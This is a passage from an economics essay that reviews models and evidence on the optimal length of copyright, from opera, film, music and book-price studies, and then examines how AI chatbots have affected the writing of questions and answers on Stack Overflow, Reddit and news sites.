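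Liebowitz and Margolis also think the brief should have counted deadweight loss against a longer term only for works that would have been created under a shorter one. If a novel would not exist without copyright, the people who can't afford it have lost nothing. This is a fair criticism of the brief, but not of Pollock's formula, which already counts the loss that way.

Liebowitz and Margolis found a much larger share of books still in print after decades than Landes and Posner did, and differences between their samples explain much of the gap. Landes and Posner found that of 10,027 books published in the United States in 1930, only 174, or 1.7%, were still in print in 2001. In Liebowitz and Margolis's sample, 41% were still in print after 58 years, including 68% of academic books, 36% of fiction and 6% of travel books. That sample came from bestseller lists and from *Book Review Digest*,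 which covered about a quarter of new titles, generally by better-known authors and publishers. Most other books never sold much to begin with. In the mid-1980s, fewer than 200 bestsellers a year, out of some 25,000 new titles, brought in nearly $1 billion of the $1.7 billion that Americans spent on adult hardbacks.

Weighting by money therefore gives a slower decay rate than counting every book equally, which favours a longer term. Pollock replies that the extra money mostly goes to people who are already rich. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves give this some support, conceding in a footnote that if bestselling authors earn far more than they could in any other job, copyright is longer than necessary for about two-thirds of the market. Boldrin and Levine leave big-name authors out of the question because those authors would write under almost any term.

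### Works that already exist

The 1998 act also extended copyright on books, films and songs that were already decades old. The extension could not encourage anyone to create works that already existed, so the public paid for twenty more years of monopoly on them and got no new works in return. The cost also began immediately. At a 7% discount rate, a loss today counts 224 times as much as the same loss 80 years from now, so Akerlof and colleagues attribute most of the act's cost to existing works. Liebowitz and Margolis agree that extending old copyrights makes no sense if incentives to create are all that matters.

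One reply is that authors may expect Congress to extend existing copyrights again, which would give them a stronger incentive to write than the official term does. But at a 7% discount rate, a perpetual copyright is worth only 0.12% more than a 100-year one, even if the work never loses value, so expecting endless extensions can't add more than that. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this effect is minor. It could even weaken the incentive, if authors conclude that a Congress willing to lengthen old copyrights might one day shorten them.

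Another reply is that owners can spend the extra money on new projects. Akerlof and colleagues answer that a film studio already makes every film it expects to be profitable, borrowing if necessary, so extra cash wouldn't make more films worth producing. The money could help a poor artist who can't borrow, but only one who owns a valuable copyright that is about to expire, and few do.

The better argument for extension, which Pollock leaves out of his formula, is that copyright encourages investment in old works. Landes and Posner imagine a publisher who reissues five forgotten novelists in the hope that one will sell. If none is under copyright, rivals can wait to see which one succeeds and print their own edition, without paying for the four failures. They also argue that a studio that pays to colourise an old film may revive demand for the black-and-white version, which anyone can sell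 if it is out of copyright.

Akerlof and colleagues think that such cases are rare, because few works have any commercial value left after so many years, and that the law often protects the new investment in other ways, such as copyright in a new translation or a trademark on a brand. This seems right for translations, but these protections don't help the publisher of forgotten novelists.

Adilov and Waldman (2006), in *Optimal copyright length and ex post investment*, model this kind of spending by assuming that a work's quality declines over time unless its owner pays to maintain it. In their simulations, if later spending is impossible, the best term is short compared with current law. If it is possible, the public's benefit rises with the length of copyright, then falls, then rises again once the term is long enough to keep owners spending. Perpetual copyright can then be best. But the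 model assumes that all spending stops when copyright ends, and Adilov and Waldman acknowledge that a smaller drop would weaken the case for perpetual copyright. They say they are not trying to show that the best real-world term is very long.

Landes and Posner's main example is Mickey Mouse, whom Disney has redesigned several times. They note that Disney announced a major makeover shortly after the 1998 act, and they doubt it would have spent as much without the act. This timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Atlanta newspaper they cite reported a Mickey makeover in April 1998, and the act took effect in October. Disney had lobbied for the extension and may have been counting on it, but it was willing to start before the extension became law.

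An owner can also limit how other people use a work. Liebowitz and Margolis ask whether a studio would have spent more than $125 million on *The Grinch* if the character could have turned up in pornography or cigarette advertisements just before the release. Landes and Posner worry that if anyone could use Mickey Mouse, the public would get tired of him, but they admit that T-shirts and the film *Shakespeare in Love* don't seem to have harmed Shakespeare.

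### Letting owners renew for a fee

If a few old works benefit from having an owner and most don't, no single term will suit both groups. To avoid this, Landes and Posner propose a short initial copyright that the owner can renew for a fee any number of times. They also mention a limited version, with an initial term of 20 years and up to six renewals of ten years each.

American law worked somewhat like this until the 1970s. Copyright lasted 28 years, and the owner could renew it once. Landes and Posner found that owners renewed fewer than 11% of the copyrights registered between 1883 and 1964, although the fee was 50 cents until 1928 and only $4 in 1977. They estimate that a copyright has an average commercial life of about 15 years. This matches Pollock's best term for the public only by coincidence, because commercial life measures how long owners find a copyright worth keeping. Renewals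 fell sharply when fees rose, so a government could choose roughly how many works stay under copyright by adjusting the fee.

A registry would make owners easier to find, as it does for land. Renewal would also remove most of the reason to lobby for longer terms, because paying the fee would normally be cheaper than changing the law. This works only if existing copyrights are renewable too, and extending those is expensive for the public. Landes and Posner do not resolve this trade-off. They also concede that renewal probably would not reduce deadweight loss, because most of it comes from valuable works whose owners would keep renewing. The main gain would be easier access to less valuable works.

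Adilov and Waldman find that renewable copyright can improve on a fixed term if works differ enough and later spending pays well, but can do harm otherwise. The Berne Convention also limits renewal, since it forbids its members to make foreign authors' rights depend on registration. Reese (2015) devoted a lecture to the legal problems Congress would face if it brought renewal back.

### Facts and costs

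The estimates and proposals are easier to compare side by side.

| Author | Method | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boldrin and Levine | Model of which works get written, with sales of new novels | Interest and decay of 8%; a quarter of value lost | About 2 years |
| Pollock | Gain and loss from one more year | Decay of 5%, discount rate of 6%; an eighth of value lost | About 15 years |
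| Productivity Commission | Review of the evidence | Most works earn money for only a few years | 15 to 25 years |
| Dourado | Share of a creator's reward that a shorter term keeps | Revenue halves every 10 years; discount rate of 2% | 28 years keeps 92% of the value of 95 |
| Akerlof and colleagues | Present value of 20 more years | Constant revenue; interest rate of 7% | No length; extension adds 0.33% |
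| Liebowitz and Margolis | Critique of the brief | Supply may respond strongly | No length; evidence insufficient |
| Landes and Posner | Renewal records | Fees deter owners of worthless works | Short term, renewable without limit |
| Adilov and Waldman | Simulation with spending after publication | Spending stops when copyright ends | Short, or possibly for ever |

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Boldrin and Levine's 0.03 and Pollock's 0.129 are both estimates of how much the public gets from the works that a little more money brings out, and the true figure could be higher than either if writers can't predict what will sell. Economists could also find out whether publishers and studios take better care of old works while they own them. The answer to each question would move the best term by years or decades.

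But we can't measure how much a reader in 2106 should count. At a 7% discount rate, a loss 80 years from now has less than a two-hundredth of the weight of the same loss today. Dourado discounts the creator's income but not the public's benefit, arguing that future generations aren't sitting around waiting to be born. Landes and Posner mention that the public's losses could be discounted at a lower rate than the creator's income, but don't pursue the idea. Dourado's approach seems better, because 7% is roughly the return investors want from a risky project, and it's hard to see why that should determine how much someone's access to a book matters. If the public's losses are also discounted at 7%, the last twenty years of copyright on new works hardly matter, because the gain and the loss are both tiny.

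Economists also disagree about whether to count the extra money that readers pay to owners as a loss. Akerlof and colleagues ignore this transfer when they measure efficiency, since nothing is destroyed, but count it heavily against the extension when they measure consumer welfare alone. The same distinction affects the argument about Mickey Mouse. Sales that Disney loses to rivals who draw him are only a transfer, but if children enjoy him less because he is everywhere, the public has lost something, and an owner who restricts his use could make people better off.

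## Do people create more when copyright lasts longer?

All of these models depend on how many more works appear when creators expect more money, a number that can't be derived from the models themselves. A government could measure it by giving half its novelists 15 years of copyright and the other half 100 years, but none has tried. Ordinary changes in the law are weaker evidence because they usually cover a whole country at once, which leaves no comparison group inside it, and they often follow lobbying by the owners of valuable old works. Li, MacGarvie and Moser (2018) add in *Dead poets' property* that copyright now lasts so long that only unusually durable works are still on sale when it ends, so books leaving copyright are not a representative sample. Economists have instead looked for differences in copyright that arose by accident, such as through a conquest, a clumsy statute or a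 cut-off date that no author could have foreseen.

### Italian opera

Around 1800 Italy was divided into separate states, and some of them adopted copyright because of the timing of Napoleon's victories, which had little to do with how well local composers were doing. Giorcelli and Moser's *Copyrights and Creativity* (2020) compares the change in the number of new operas in states that adopted copyright with the change in states that did not. This comparison cancels out the effect of anything that affected opera everywhere, such as a new fashion in singing.

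The states with copyright produced significantly more operas. The operas were also better, judged by their immediate success and by how long they stayed popular. But Giorcelli and Moser found no benefit from extending copyright beyond the composer's life. Both results fit the models, since introducing copyright gives a composer money within a few years, while extending it after death pays only the heirs.

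Conquest brought more than copyright, and the comparison removes only what changed in both groups of states. If French rule also brought richer audiences to the same states at the same time, their effect would look like an effect of copyright. Lunney, a law professor at Texas A&M University, points out in *Reflections on the Use and Misuse of Economic Analysis in Copyright* (2026) that anyone who copied an opera still had to hire singers and an orchestra, rehearse and find a theatre. This gave composers some protection from cheap rivals even without copyright, while a book might have no other protection. That is a good reason not to assume the effect would be as large for text, but it doesn't explain why output rose.

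According to Scherer, Verdi composed less once copyright had made him rich. This doesn't contradict the finding, because a state's total can rise while its most successful composer slows down. The American law of 1891 is a better counterexample. It protected foreign authors for the first time, so English writers could earn money from American readers. Hui and Png, in *On the Supply of Creative Work*, cite earlier research that found the law had little effect on authors in either country, though they call the evidence fragmentary.

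### Films

Indian film-makers lost a large part of their income within a few years as video recorders and cable television, which spread between 1985 and 2000, made it easy to watch films without paying. Telang and Waldfogel, in *Piracy and new product creation* (2018), estimate that a film of a given rating and rank earned between a third and a half less than before. The number of new films, which had grown steadily from 1960 to 1985, then fell markedly.

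Telang and Waldfogel describe their evidence of piracy as circumstantial. Cable channels also gave people something else to watch, which could have hurt cinemas without any piracy. This weakens the case that piracy was to blame, but it matters less for the models, because film-makers earned less and made fewer films in either case. Telang and Waldfogel attribute the change after 2000 to stronger enforcement and new markets, including multiplex cinemas. Lunney replies that investors were building the multiplexes inside shopping malls and wanted good films to draw in shoppers, so some of the money for films came from the shops and had nothing to do with copyright.

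In the United States, by contrast, video recorders were good for film-makers. Studios had gone to court to stop the machines, but by 1986 they were earning more from prerecorded tapes than from cinemas. Hui and Png used the spread of recorders to test whether a bigger market leads to more films. They counted films longer than 60 minutes in 38 countries from 1990 to 2000 and compared the counts with each country's income and its numbers of video recorders and televisions. They controlled for fixed differences between countries and for trends common to all of them.

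By Hui and Png's estimates, a 1% rise in American ownership of video recorders in 2000, or 855,000 machines, was associated with 12 to 15 more films, an increase of 0.9% to 1.1% over the 1,305 made there that year. The percentage varies by country because they assume that every extra million recorders brings the same number of films everywhere. For the average country in their sample, the same estimates imply an increase of 1.3% to 1.6%.

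Film production could also affect recorder ownership, since people buy recorders to watch films. To deal with this, Hui and Png predicted recorder ownership from ownership of hi-fi stereos and CD players, which new films should not affect, and got similar results. This helps only if hi-fi and CD player ownership has no other connection to film production. In a country where people are spending more of their money on entertainment, sales of hi-fis, recorders and cinema tickets might all rise.

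Hui and Png also tested the effect of the 1998 American extension, but this test is much weaker. At a 7% interest rate, the extension added about 0.47% to the value of a work made for an employer, as most studio films are, even if the work never lost value. With a supply elasticity of 1, the United States would have made about six more films a year. Hui and Png had 11 years of American data, only two of them after the act. They estimated 69 extra films a year, with a standard error of 178, so their method could not have detected an increase of six. They call the act a giveaway to owners of existing works. They are probably right, but the present-value arithmetic of Akerlof and colleagues is better evidence for this than their regression.

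In *Copyright law and the supply of creative work*, Png and Wang followed 23 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Nineteen of them lengthened copyright at various times between 1991 and 2005, so Png and Wang could compare countries that had already extended it with countries that hadn't yet. They found no statistically robust evidence that longer copyright led to more films. They argue that films are a favourable case for copyright, because films last a long time and film-makers rarely need to build on someone else's. A European directive on rental rights was also aimed at the film industry. They conclude that if even film production doesn't respond to big changes in the law, the case for copyright is "weak indeed".

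That goes further than their evidence on length allows. With an elasticity of 1 and the same 7% discount rate, 20 more years of copyright would add less than one film a year in a country that makes 200, and annual film counts vary by far more than that. The seventeen economists would therefore have predicted no visible change, whether film-makers care a great deal about money or not at all. The study does count against the suggestion by Liebowitz and Margolis that thousands of creators might start work if their expected pay rose slightly. If that were common among film-makers, some of the 19 extensions should have led to a noticeable rise in production.

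### Recorded music

Music revenue has fallen by far more than any copyright extension could raise it. When people began sharing song files over the internet around 2000, an unauthorised copy became almost free and nearly identical to the original. According to Lunney, annual American record sales fell by $13 billion between 1999 and 2013, while concert revenue rose by only $2.8 billion. He counts about half a dozen studies of the period, several of them his own, and none found that musicians released less music. Some found that quantity and quality both rose. In most of his own regressions, which go back to the early 1960s, higher revenue in one year was correlated with less or worse music in the next, though this doesn't show that the money was the cause.

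Lunney finds these studies the most persuasive, and admits that this may be because he wrote some of them. They improve on the opera research because the copying was real and widespread, and the data on sales, concerts and releases are far better. But the cost of recording and distributing music was also falling sharply in those years. A musician who earns half as much can still release an album if it costs a tenth as much to make, so steady output doesn't show what lower revenue would have done on its own. The longer regressions have a similar problem, because record companies' revenue can rise in ways that offer little to new musicians, as when listeners bought their old records again on CD.

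Lunney also offers a reason why extra money might lead to so little new work. The top tenth of albums take 98.5% of sales, the top tenth of films take about three-quarters of American cinema revenue, and the top tenth of British literary authors take 70% of royalties. Copyright pays in proportion to sales, so a measure that gives one more dollar to a song with 15,000 streams gives $66,667 more to a song with a billion, whose owner didn't need the money. Pollock's formula already counts the loss to listeners who go without the hit because of its price, but it treats the $66,667 as a transfer.

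Lunney's suggestion that markets like these produce too many works even without copyright is more doubtful. He relies on the economics of superstars, in which everyone listens to their favourite even if they like it only slightly more than the next. A new star then takes most of the old one's audience and collects nearly all the money, but adds little to what listeners enjoy. On this theory, too many people try to become the star, and the right policy is a tax. The theory predicts sales as uneven as these, but so does Pollock's power law, and most readers own more than one novel, so they don't choose only their favourite. The theory does show that the number of new works can rise without the public gaining much.

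### Prices after Britain's 1814 act

The studies of prices begin with a British law of 1814. Parliament set out to clarify publishers' duty to deposit books in research libraries, and a member who was also an author used the opportunity to lengthen copyright. Until then, copyright lasted 14 years if the author died within 14 years of the first edition, and 28 if the author lived longer. The new law protected every book for 28 years, or until the author's death if that came later. Few authors then lived long enough after a first edition to gain much from the lifetime term. In practice, living authors gained almost nothing, while books whose authors died within 14 years of the first edition gained 14 years.

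Li and colleagues compared how the prices of the two groups changed after 1814. Doubling the length of copyright was associated with a rise of roughly 50% in the price of a book. They attribute this to publishers selling an expensive edition first, to readers who couldn't wait, and then a cheaper one to everyone else. A publisher with little time left on the copyright had to bring out the cheap edition soon, but another 14 years let him delay it.

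This suggests a flaw in Pollock's formula, which assumes that copyright destroys the same share of a work's value each year, however long it lasts. If publishers keep prices high for longer when the term is longer, adding a year to the term also reduces access in earlier years. It also brings in more money in those years, when creators value it most, so correcting the flaw could make the best term either longer or shorter.

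The comparison is convincing as long as nothing else, such as a growing taste for recent classics, pushed up the prices of dead authors' books relative to living authors' books. It also usefully covers terms of 14 to 28 years, the range in which many proposed best terms fall. Its weakness is the age of the market. Liebowitz (2023) points out in *Have We Misunderstood Copyright's Consequences?* that the main customers were commercial lending libraries. A library could spread the cost of a book over dozens of borrowers, so a 50% price rise probably kept fewer readers away than it would today.

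### Novels on either side of 1923

A modern test uses the 1998 American act, because it did not revive copyrights that had already ended. A novel from 1922 left copyright at the end of 1997, while one from 1923 stayed in copyright until the end of 2018. No novelist in the early 1920s could have known this would happen, so bestsellers from just before and just after the cutoff should otherwise be much alike. Three researchers have used this comparison and reached very different conclusions.

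*Property Rights and the Efficient Exploitation of Copyrighted Works* (Heald, 2008) compared bestsellers from a period of about twenty years spanning the public-domain cutoff. The books out of copyright were more likely to be in print. Prices did not differ across the 287 titles still available, but among 40 novels that had stayed popular, copyrighted ones cost between 41% and 81% more. Among Penguin Classics paperbacks, which share a publisher and format, copyrighted titles cost 56% more per page.

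Reimers (2019), in *Copyright and Generic Entry in Book Publishing*, compared what readers lost from copyright with what owners gained, using the editions and prices of the ten bestselling novels of each year from 1910 to 1936. A summary by the American Economic Association, *Lengthy copyrights and orphaned books* (2019), reports that copyrighted titles had 26 fewer editions in 2013 and that prices differed by about 27%. Reimers concluded that readers lost significantly more than owners gained, except in the case of a few blockbusters such as *All Quiet on the Western Front*. Shortening copyright by one year would benefit readers by a couple of million dollars a year, mostly by bringing back orphan works, books whose owners nobody can identify.

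Reimers's conclusion depends on how much a free copy is worth. In a 2013 draft, she estimated that ending a title's copyright raises readers' benefit by $200 to $50,000 a year and lowers publishers' profits by $100 to $37,000. About a third of the readers' benefit comes from free digital editions on sites such as Project Gutenberg. She counted a free download as equal to an Amazon sale, and she inferred Amazon's sales from hourly changes in each book's ranking, treating an improvement as roughly one copy sold.

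According to *Copyright and Generic Entry in Book Publishing: Comment*, a critique of Reimers's article, this method counts far too few sales of the most popular titles, and her data contain too many downloads. With corrected data, her model shows that copyright benefits the public, and the benefit is larger than the harm she had found. The price difference also shrinks and is no longer statistically significant when the sample includes only new books. Her draft had found a significant price effect only for e-books. The finding that copyright raises the price of old novels in general therefore looks fragile.

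Liebowitz took the ten bestselling novels of each year from 1895 to 1950 and looked at their sales in 2004. He based his comparison on counts of copies sold from BookScan, which publishers use to track their books. Reimers had access to the same data but used them only to see how her Amazon sales figures compared with the whole market.

| | Titles sold | Average copies in 2004 | Median copies | Average list price per edition |
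|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under copyright | 110 | 8,799 | 178 | $20.63 |
| Out of copyright | 108 | 2,320 | 7.5 | $17.86 |

The copyrighted novels cost 16% more and sold almost four times as many copies. They were also slightly more likely to sell at all, which contradicts Heald. Liebowitz blames the trade directory that Heald and Reimers used. Some publishers print a book only when someone orders it, so they can list thousands of old titles at almost no cost. Of the 774 editions of old bestsellers that Liebowitz found in the directory, 480 sold nothing in 2004, and 311 sold nothing in 13 years. One publisher listed 117 paperbacks at $1.99 and sold none of them. Heald used the lowest listed price for each title, so editions like these could have hidden a real difference in price. In Reimers's data, two such publishers account for 1,633 of the 2,862 print editions, and fewer than a third of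 those ever sold a copy.

Liebowitz thinks copyrighted books sell better because the owner has a reason to promote them. A publisher who gets a novel on to school reading lists, or a better shelf in the shops, keeps the extra sales only if nobody else can print it. This is the investment in old works that Landes and Posner described and Pollock left out. If copyright made a book more available to readers, there would be no deadweight loss to weigh against the incentive to create. In Pollock's formula, α would be zero or less and the best term would be infinite. Liebowitz says his results make indefinitely renewable copyright more likely to be the best policy.

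The sales gap is large, but it is less certain that copyright caused it. Liebowitz's sample covers 28 years on each side of the copyright cutoff, so the copyrighted novels are about a generation newer on average. Readers in 2004 may have preferred a novel from 1940 to one from 1900 for its language or attitudes. Liebowitz raises this problem and tries to deal with it. Free digital copies could also have replaced sales of the older novels, although he notes that e-books hardly mattered in 2004. In her draft, Reimers found that Amazon and British libraries also supplied more copies of copyrighted titles, but she could not say how much of the difference was due to free downloads.

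Even if promotion explains the whole gap, the extra sales may not benefit the public. A novel on a bookstore's front table displaces another novel, and a reader who buys it because of its placement may be no better off than with the other. Liebowitz's count doesn't measure this, and it covers only books that were once among the ten most popular of their year. Hardly any of the ordinary books that Landes and Posner traced stayed in print that long, and the rest don't sell enough to be worth promoting. The case for free access is strongest for these forgotten books, but Reimers and Liebowitz mostly argue about popular ones.

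### Science books in wartime

Copyright can also hold back new work by raising the price of the old work it builds on. In 1942 the American government let publishers reprint science books whose copyrights belonged to the enemy. Biasi and Moser (2018), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, found that the price of German-owned titles fell by 25% on average. To see how cheaper books affected research, they traced later citations to 334 of the reprinted books and to 1,683 Swiss books, whose copyrights the programme did not affect.

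Biasi and Moser compared citations to the same book by authors writing in English, who could buy the reprints, with citations by authors writing in other languages, who mostly could not. They then checked whether the Swiss books showed the same gap. Combining the two comparisons, they found that English-language citations to the reprinted books rose by an extra 67%. Each 10% fall in price was associated with 43% more citations. The cheap copies spread to libraries that were not rich, and citations rose most in the places that received them. New doctorates and American patents that drew on the books showed the same pattern.

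The study's weak point is that publishers presumably reprinted the books American scientists most wanted, some of them for the war effort, and citations to those might have risen anyway. The library evidence makes this less likely to explain the result, because a general rise in interest wouldn't be concentrated in the towns that had copies. The study is also limited as a guide to policy. The books already existed, so removing the copyright could not have discouraged anyone from writing them, and the study doesn't show whether German scientists would have written as much if they had expected the removal.

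Reuse is one of the two things Pollock omits, and he expects that including it would shorten the optimal copyright term. Biasi and Moser give a reason to think the omission is large, at least for science, where nearly every book draws on others. Li and colleagues also cite research by Abhishek Nagaraj, who studied reuse on Wikipedia, to support the view that copyright discourages new work based on old.

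### How close this comes to a supply elasticity

Evidence from opera and film suggests that some copyright leads people to create more works. Opera also supports the view that extra years mostly raise prices, but the tests behind that view could hardly have shown an increase in new works, because twenty more years at the end of an already long term add almost nothing to what a creator expects to earn. Nobody has studied what happens to output when copyright goes from, say, 10 years to 20. The 1814 act lengthened copyright from 14 years to 28, but the books that gained were by authors who were already dead.

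A supply elasticity compares output with expected revenue, and most of these studies measure only one of the two.

| Study | Change in creators' revenue | Change in output | Implied supply elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giorcelli and Moser, opera | Not measured | More and better operas | Above zero |
| Telang and Waldfogel, Indian films | Down by a third to a half | Marked fall | Above zero |
| Hui and Png, films in 38 countries | Not measured; 1% more video recorders | 0.9% to 1.1% more American films | Perhaps 1 or higher |
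| Png and Wang, films in 23 countries | Probably up by less than 1% | No robust change | Could be almost anything |
| Studies of music reviewed by Lunney | Record sales down $13 billion a year, concerts up $2.8 billion | No fall | About zero, if costs had not fallen |

Hui and Png come closest to measuring the elasticity of supply. Films earn money in cinemas as well as on tape, so 1% more recorders probably raised film-makers' revenue by less than 1%. If revenue rose by 0.5%, the elasticity would be about 2, and Pollock's best term would be about 25 years, compared with 15 at his default elasticity of 1. If the music studies are right and the elasticity is close to zero, the best term would be a year or less. This range covers almost all of the short terms that economists have proposed. Neither the film nor the music evidence supports a term of a century, although Liebowitz's argument about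 promotion could, because it doesn't depend on supply.

Film and music may differ because a film needs a large sum before anyone sees it, and investors won't fund one they expect to lose money on, while many people write and record songs in the evenings after work. If so, the elasticity depends on how much of the work of making something has to be paid for, and it should be higher for an investigative newspaper than for a hobbyist's blog.

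None of the studies can show whether longer copyright leads to more unpaid writing, because they count works made to sell. Opera composers wrote for theatres, film companies made films for paying audiences, and even the amateur musicians in the later data had put a recording on the market. Someone who explains on a forum how to fix a boiler earns nothing from copyright, however long it lasts, so a percentage change in revenue is meaningless for that answer. Whatever leads people to write more or fewer such answers has to be measured another way.

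## Do people write less for the web when AI is trained on their text?

Most people who write for the web never receive a royalty, but they usually benefit in other ways. Newspapers pay their reporters from subscriptions and advertising. Food bloggers earn a little from adverts when people visit their pages, and consultants publish articles to attract clients. People who answer strangers' questions are mostly unpaid. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research on why they do it. People share what they know when reputation, reciprocity and a sense of belonging outweigh the time and effort. Many also enjoy it, and points and badges encourage them. Whether they continue depends more on fairness and mutual obligation than on material reward.

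People also write for the web when they ask questions. Someone who posts a program's error message only wants the program fixed, but the post and its replies are useful training text.

Forum users don't earn money from copyright, so it influences how much they write far less than it does for novelists. AI can still reduce the supply of text by weakening other reasons to write. People who get an answer from a model don't need to post their question on a website, and writers who depend on visits or thanks get fewer of both. Contributors who object to training may stop posting. Websites may also block the programs that collect text for AI developers or put their text behind a paywall, which makes the text harder for developers to get. Payment could reverse only some of these losses.

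### People who ask a model instead

The clearest record comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers ask and answer technical questions. Users vote on each other's posts and earn reputation points, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
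| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| July 2026 | 1,442 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The July figure comes from PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* and the others from Cornelißen's (2026) *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*. Both used the site's public database, which leaves out deleted questions. Cornelißen points out that older months have had more time for deletions, so the true fall is probably steeper.

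The number of questions on Stack Overflow began to fall long before ChatGPT. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start to around 2014, and by November 2022 the site had lost 47% of its monthly questions. But that is a fall of only about 7% a year, and at the same rate programmers would still have asked about 82,000 questions in September 2026. The timing of the faster fall since ChatGPT also fits the spread of AI among programmers. In the site's annual survey, the share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

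The early studies tried to separate the effect of ChatGPT from the older decline. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared Stack Overflow with its Russian and Chinese counterparts and with two mathematics sites, where ChatGPT should have been less of a substitute. It estimated that posts fell by 15.6%. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarises a 2024 estimate of a 25% fall within six months of the release, with the largest drops in the most widely used programming languages. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found 22% fewer answers, 425,391 against 543,533, but this is a before-and-after count, so some of the difference comes from the older decline.

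In 2023 the voting on posts had hardly changed, which suggested that people were taking good and bad questions alike to ChatGPT. Later data show a shift toward harder questions. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions from 2020 to 2025, mainly about the programming language Python. Basic questions made up about a third before ChatGPT's release and 6.7% three years after it. Advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. The easy questions disappeared mostly from popular topics, where models had plenty of text to learn from, while rare topics gained share.

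Han and colleagues conclude that complex and uncommon knowledge persists, but they measured shares of questions while the total number was collapsing. If the same shares held across the whole site, programmers asked about 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and about 2,200 in December 2025. On that rough calculation, basic questions fell by 99% and advanced ones by 86%.

*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) sorted Stack Overflow users by what they did on the site in the year before ChatGPT and followed them for a year after it. Regular answerers, about 2% of users, posted significantly fewer answers. This doesn't show that they were less willing to help, because they also had fewer questions to choose from. Regular askers posted fewer questions but more answers. Their answers became more like the ones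 ChatGPT gave to the same questions, and the people they answered accepted them less often than before. Some of the new text on the site is probably AI-generated, even though Stack Overflow bans such posts.

The company's senior vice-president for community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), replied that predictions of its demise "confuse a change in how people access knowledge" with the disappearance of the knowledge. That is fair for the old answers, which are still there and useful, but people have nearly stopped adding new ones.

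*Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* presents a more hopeful economic model, in which people contribute to a public resource because they want it to be good. Once AI can make similar contributions, they have more reason to make ones that take more effort, and the resource's overall quality rises. The growing share of hard questions fits this prediction, but their falling number does not. A likely reason for the mismatch is that the AI in the model adds to the public resource, whereas ChatGPT answers people in private, where nobody else can look up the answers.

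### Why Reddit looks different

Reddit's record since 2022 has been very different from Stack Overflow's. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) compared 26 communities where people ask practical questions, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, with 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting, where a chatbot is less of a substitute. They counted posts from December 2021 to May 2022 and in the same months a year later. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.4% to a rise of 14%.

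They also list earlier estimates, which disagree widely.

| Site | Compared with | Change in posts after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | Other websites | −25% |
| Stack Overflow | Other activity on the same site | −14% |
| 17 Reddit advice communities | The same communities a year earlier | −8.3% |
| Reddit developer communities | The same communities a year earlier | No fall |
| 26 Reddit advice communities | 90 hobby communities in the same months | +5.1% |

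Ibrahim and Zaki think much of the disagreement comes from trends that were already under way. To check, they ran their own comparison at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when its effect must have been zero. In communities for idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, posts fell by 18.3% after ChatGPT relative to the hobby communities. But these communities had already been losing about 18% a year for at least five years, so the drop isn't strong evidence that people took their questions to a chatbot.

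This is a good reason to doubt the exact size of the early Stack Overflow estimates, which could include the effects of problems specific to that site. But it can't explain a 99% fall in under four years.

The Reddit result also has limits. With 26 advice communities, the method could reliably detect only a fall of about 14% or more, so the lower bound is tight partly because the estimate happened to be positive. The main comparison also ends in May 2023, when fewer people used chatbots. From 2021–22 to 2024–25, posts in the advice communities rose by 24% relative to the hobby ones, but in those years Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit and began putting AI-written summaries (AI Overviews) above its search results. Either could have changed how many people reached Reddit.

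Machine-written posts could also have hidden a fall in human ones. Ibrahim and Zaki ran 274,411 posts through a program that scores how machine-like a text is. They estimate that AI-written posts grew by only 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones, while hiding a fall of 8.3% would have taken 5.1 points. This is fairly reassuring about questions, but the evidence on replies is weaker. Neither of the two programs they tried detected a relative rise in machine-written replies, but neither could reliably spot replies by DeepSeek-V3 or GLM-5.2, two of the four AI models they tested.

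Chatbots are good at programming questions, and a person can check the answers by running the code. Someone who asks Reddit about a landlord may also want to hear from people who have been through the same thing. Research on Wikipedia cited by Kim and colleagues fits this explanation, since page views and edits fell more for articles that overlapped heavily with what ChatGPT would say. Stack Overflow is probably close to the worst case for a text site, so we shouldn't expect the same of every forum.

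### Readers who don't visit

Losing readers matters most to sites that depend on advertising, but the evidence so far doesn't show that news sites in general have lost them. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), an analysis for the European Parliament, describes an early study by Duch-Brown and co-authors that compared news traffic in the United States, where Google had introduced AI Overviews, with traffic in the EU, where it had not yet. Total traffic to American news sites held steady. When ChatGPT began to include links in its answers, visits and page views rose, though each visitor looked at fewer pages.

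Peukert also draws on older research about Google News, which shows headlines and links from many newspapers. Publishers complained that it took their readers, but visits to news sites fell by 8% to 14% after Google closed it in Spain. German sites that agreed to appear in it gained about 8% more visits. From all this, he infers that generative AI could increase the audience for news, at least on average.

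The comparison with Google News is weaker than it looks because a good summary may remove the reason to click that a headline gives readers. Some publishers can also gain while others lose even if the total is steady, and Peukert himself expects the effect to vary with the size and type of publisher. A site whose articles mostly answer simple factual questions seems more exposed than one that breaks its own stories. The study covers a short period soon after the feature appeared, and people's habits may have changed since.

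The result is similar for unpaid writing on Reddit. Ibrahim and Zaki report another group's finding that AI Overviews raised daily comments by 12% in the communities that appear in Google's results, with no detectable change in the number of posts.

### Contributors who withhold their work

In every case so far, people wrote less because they or their readers needed the site less. Contributors might also write less because they object to training, but most of the evidence for this comes from images.

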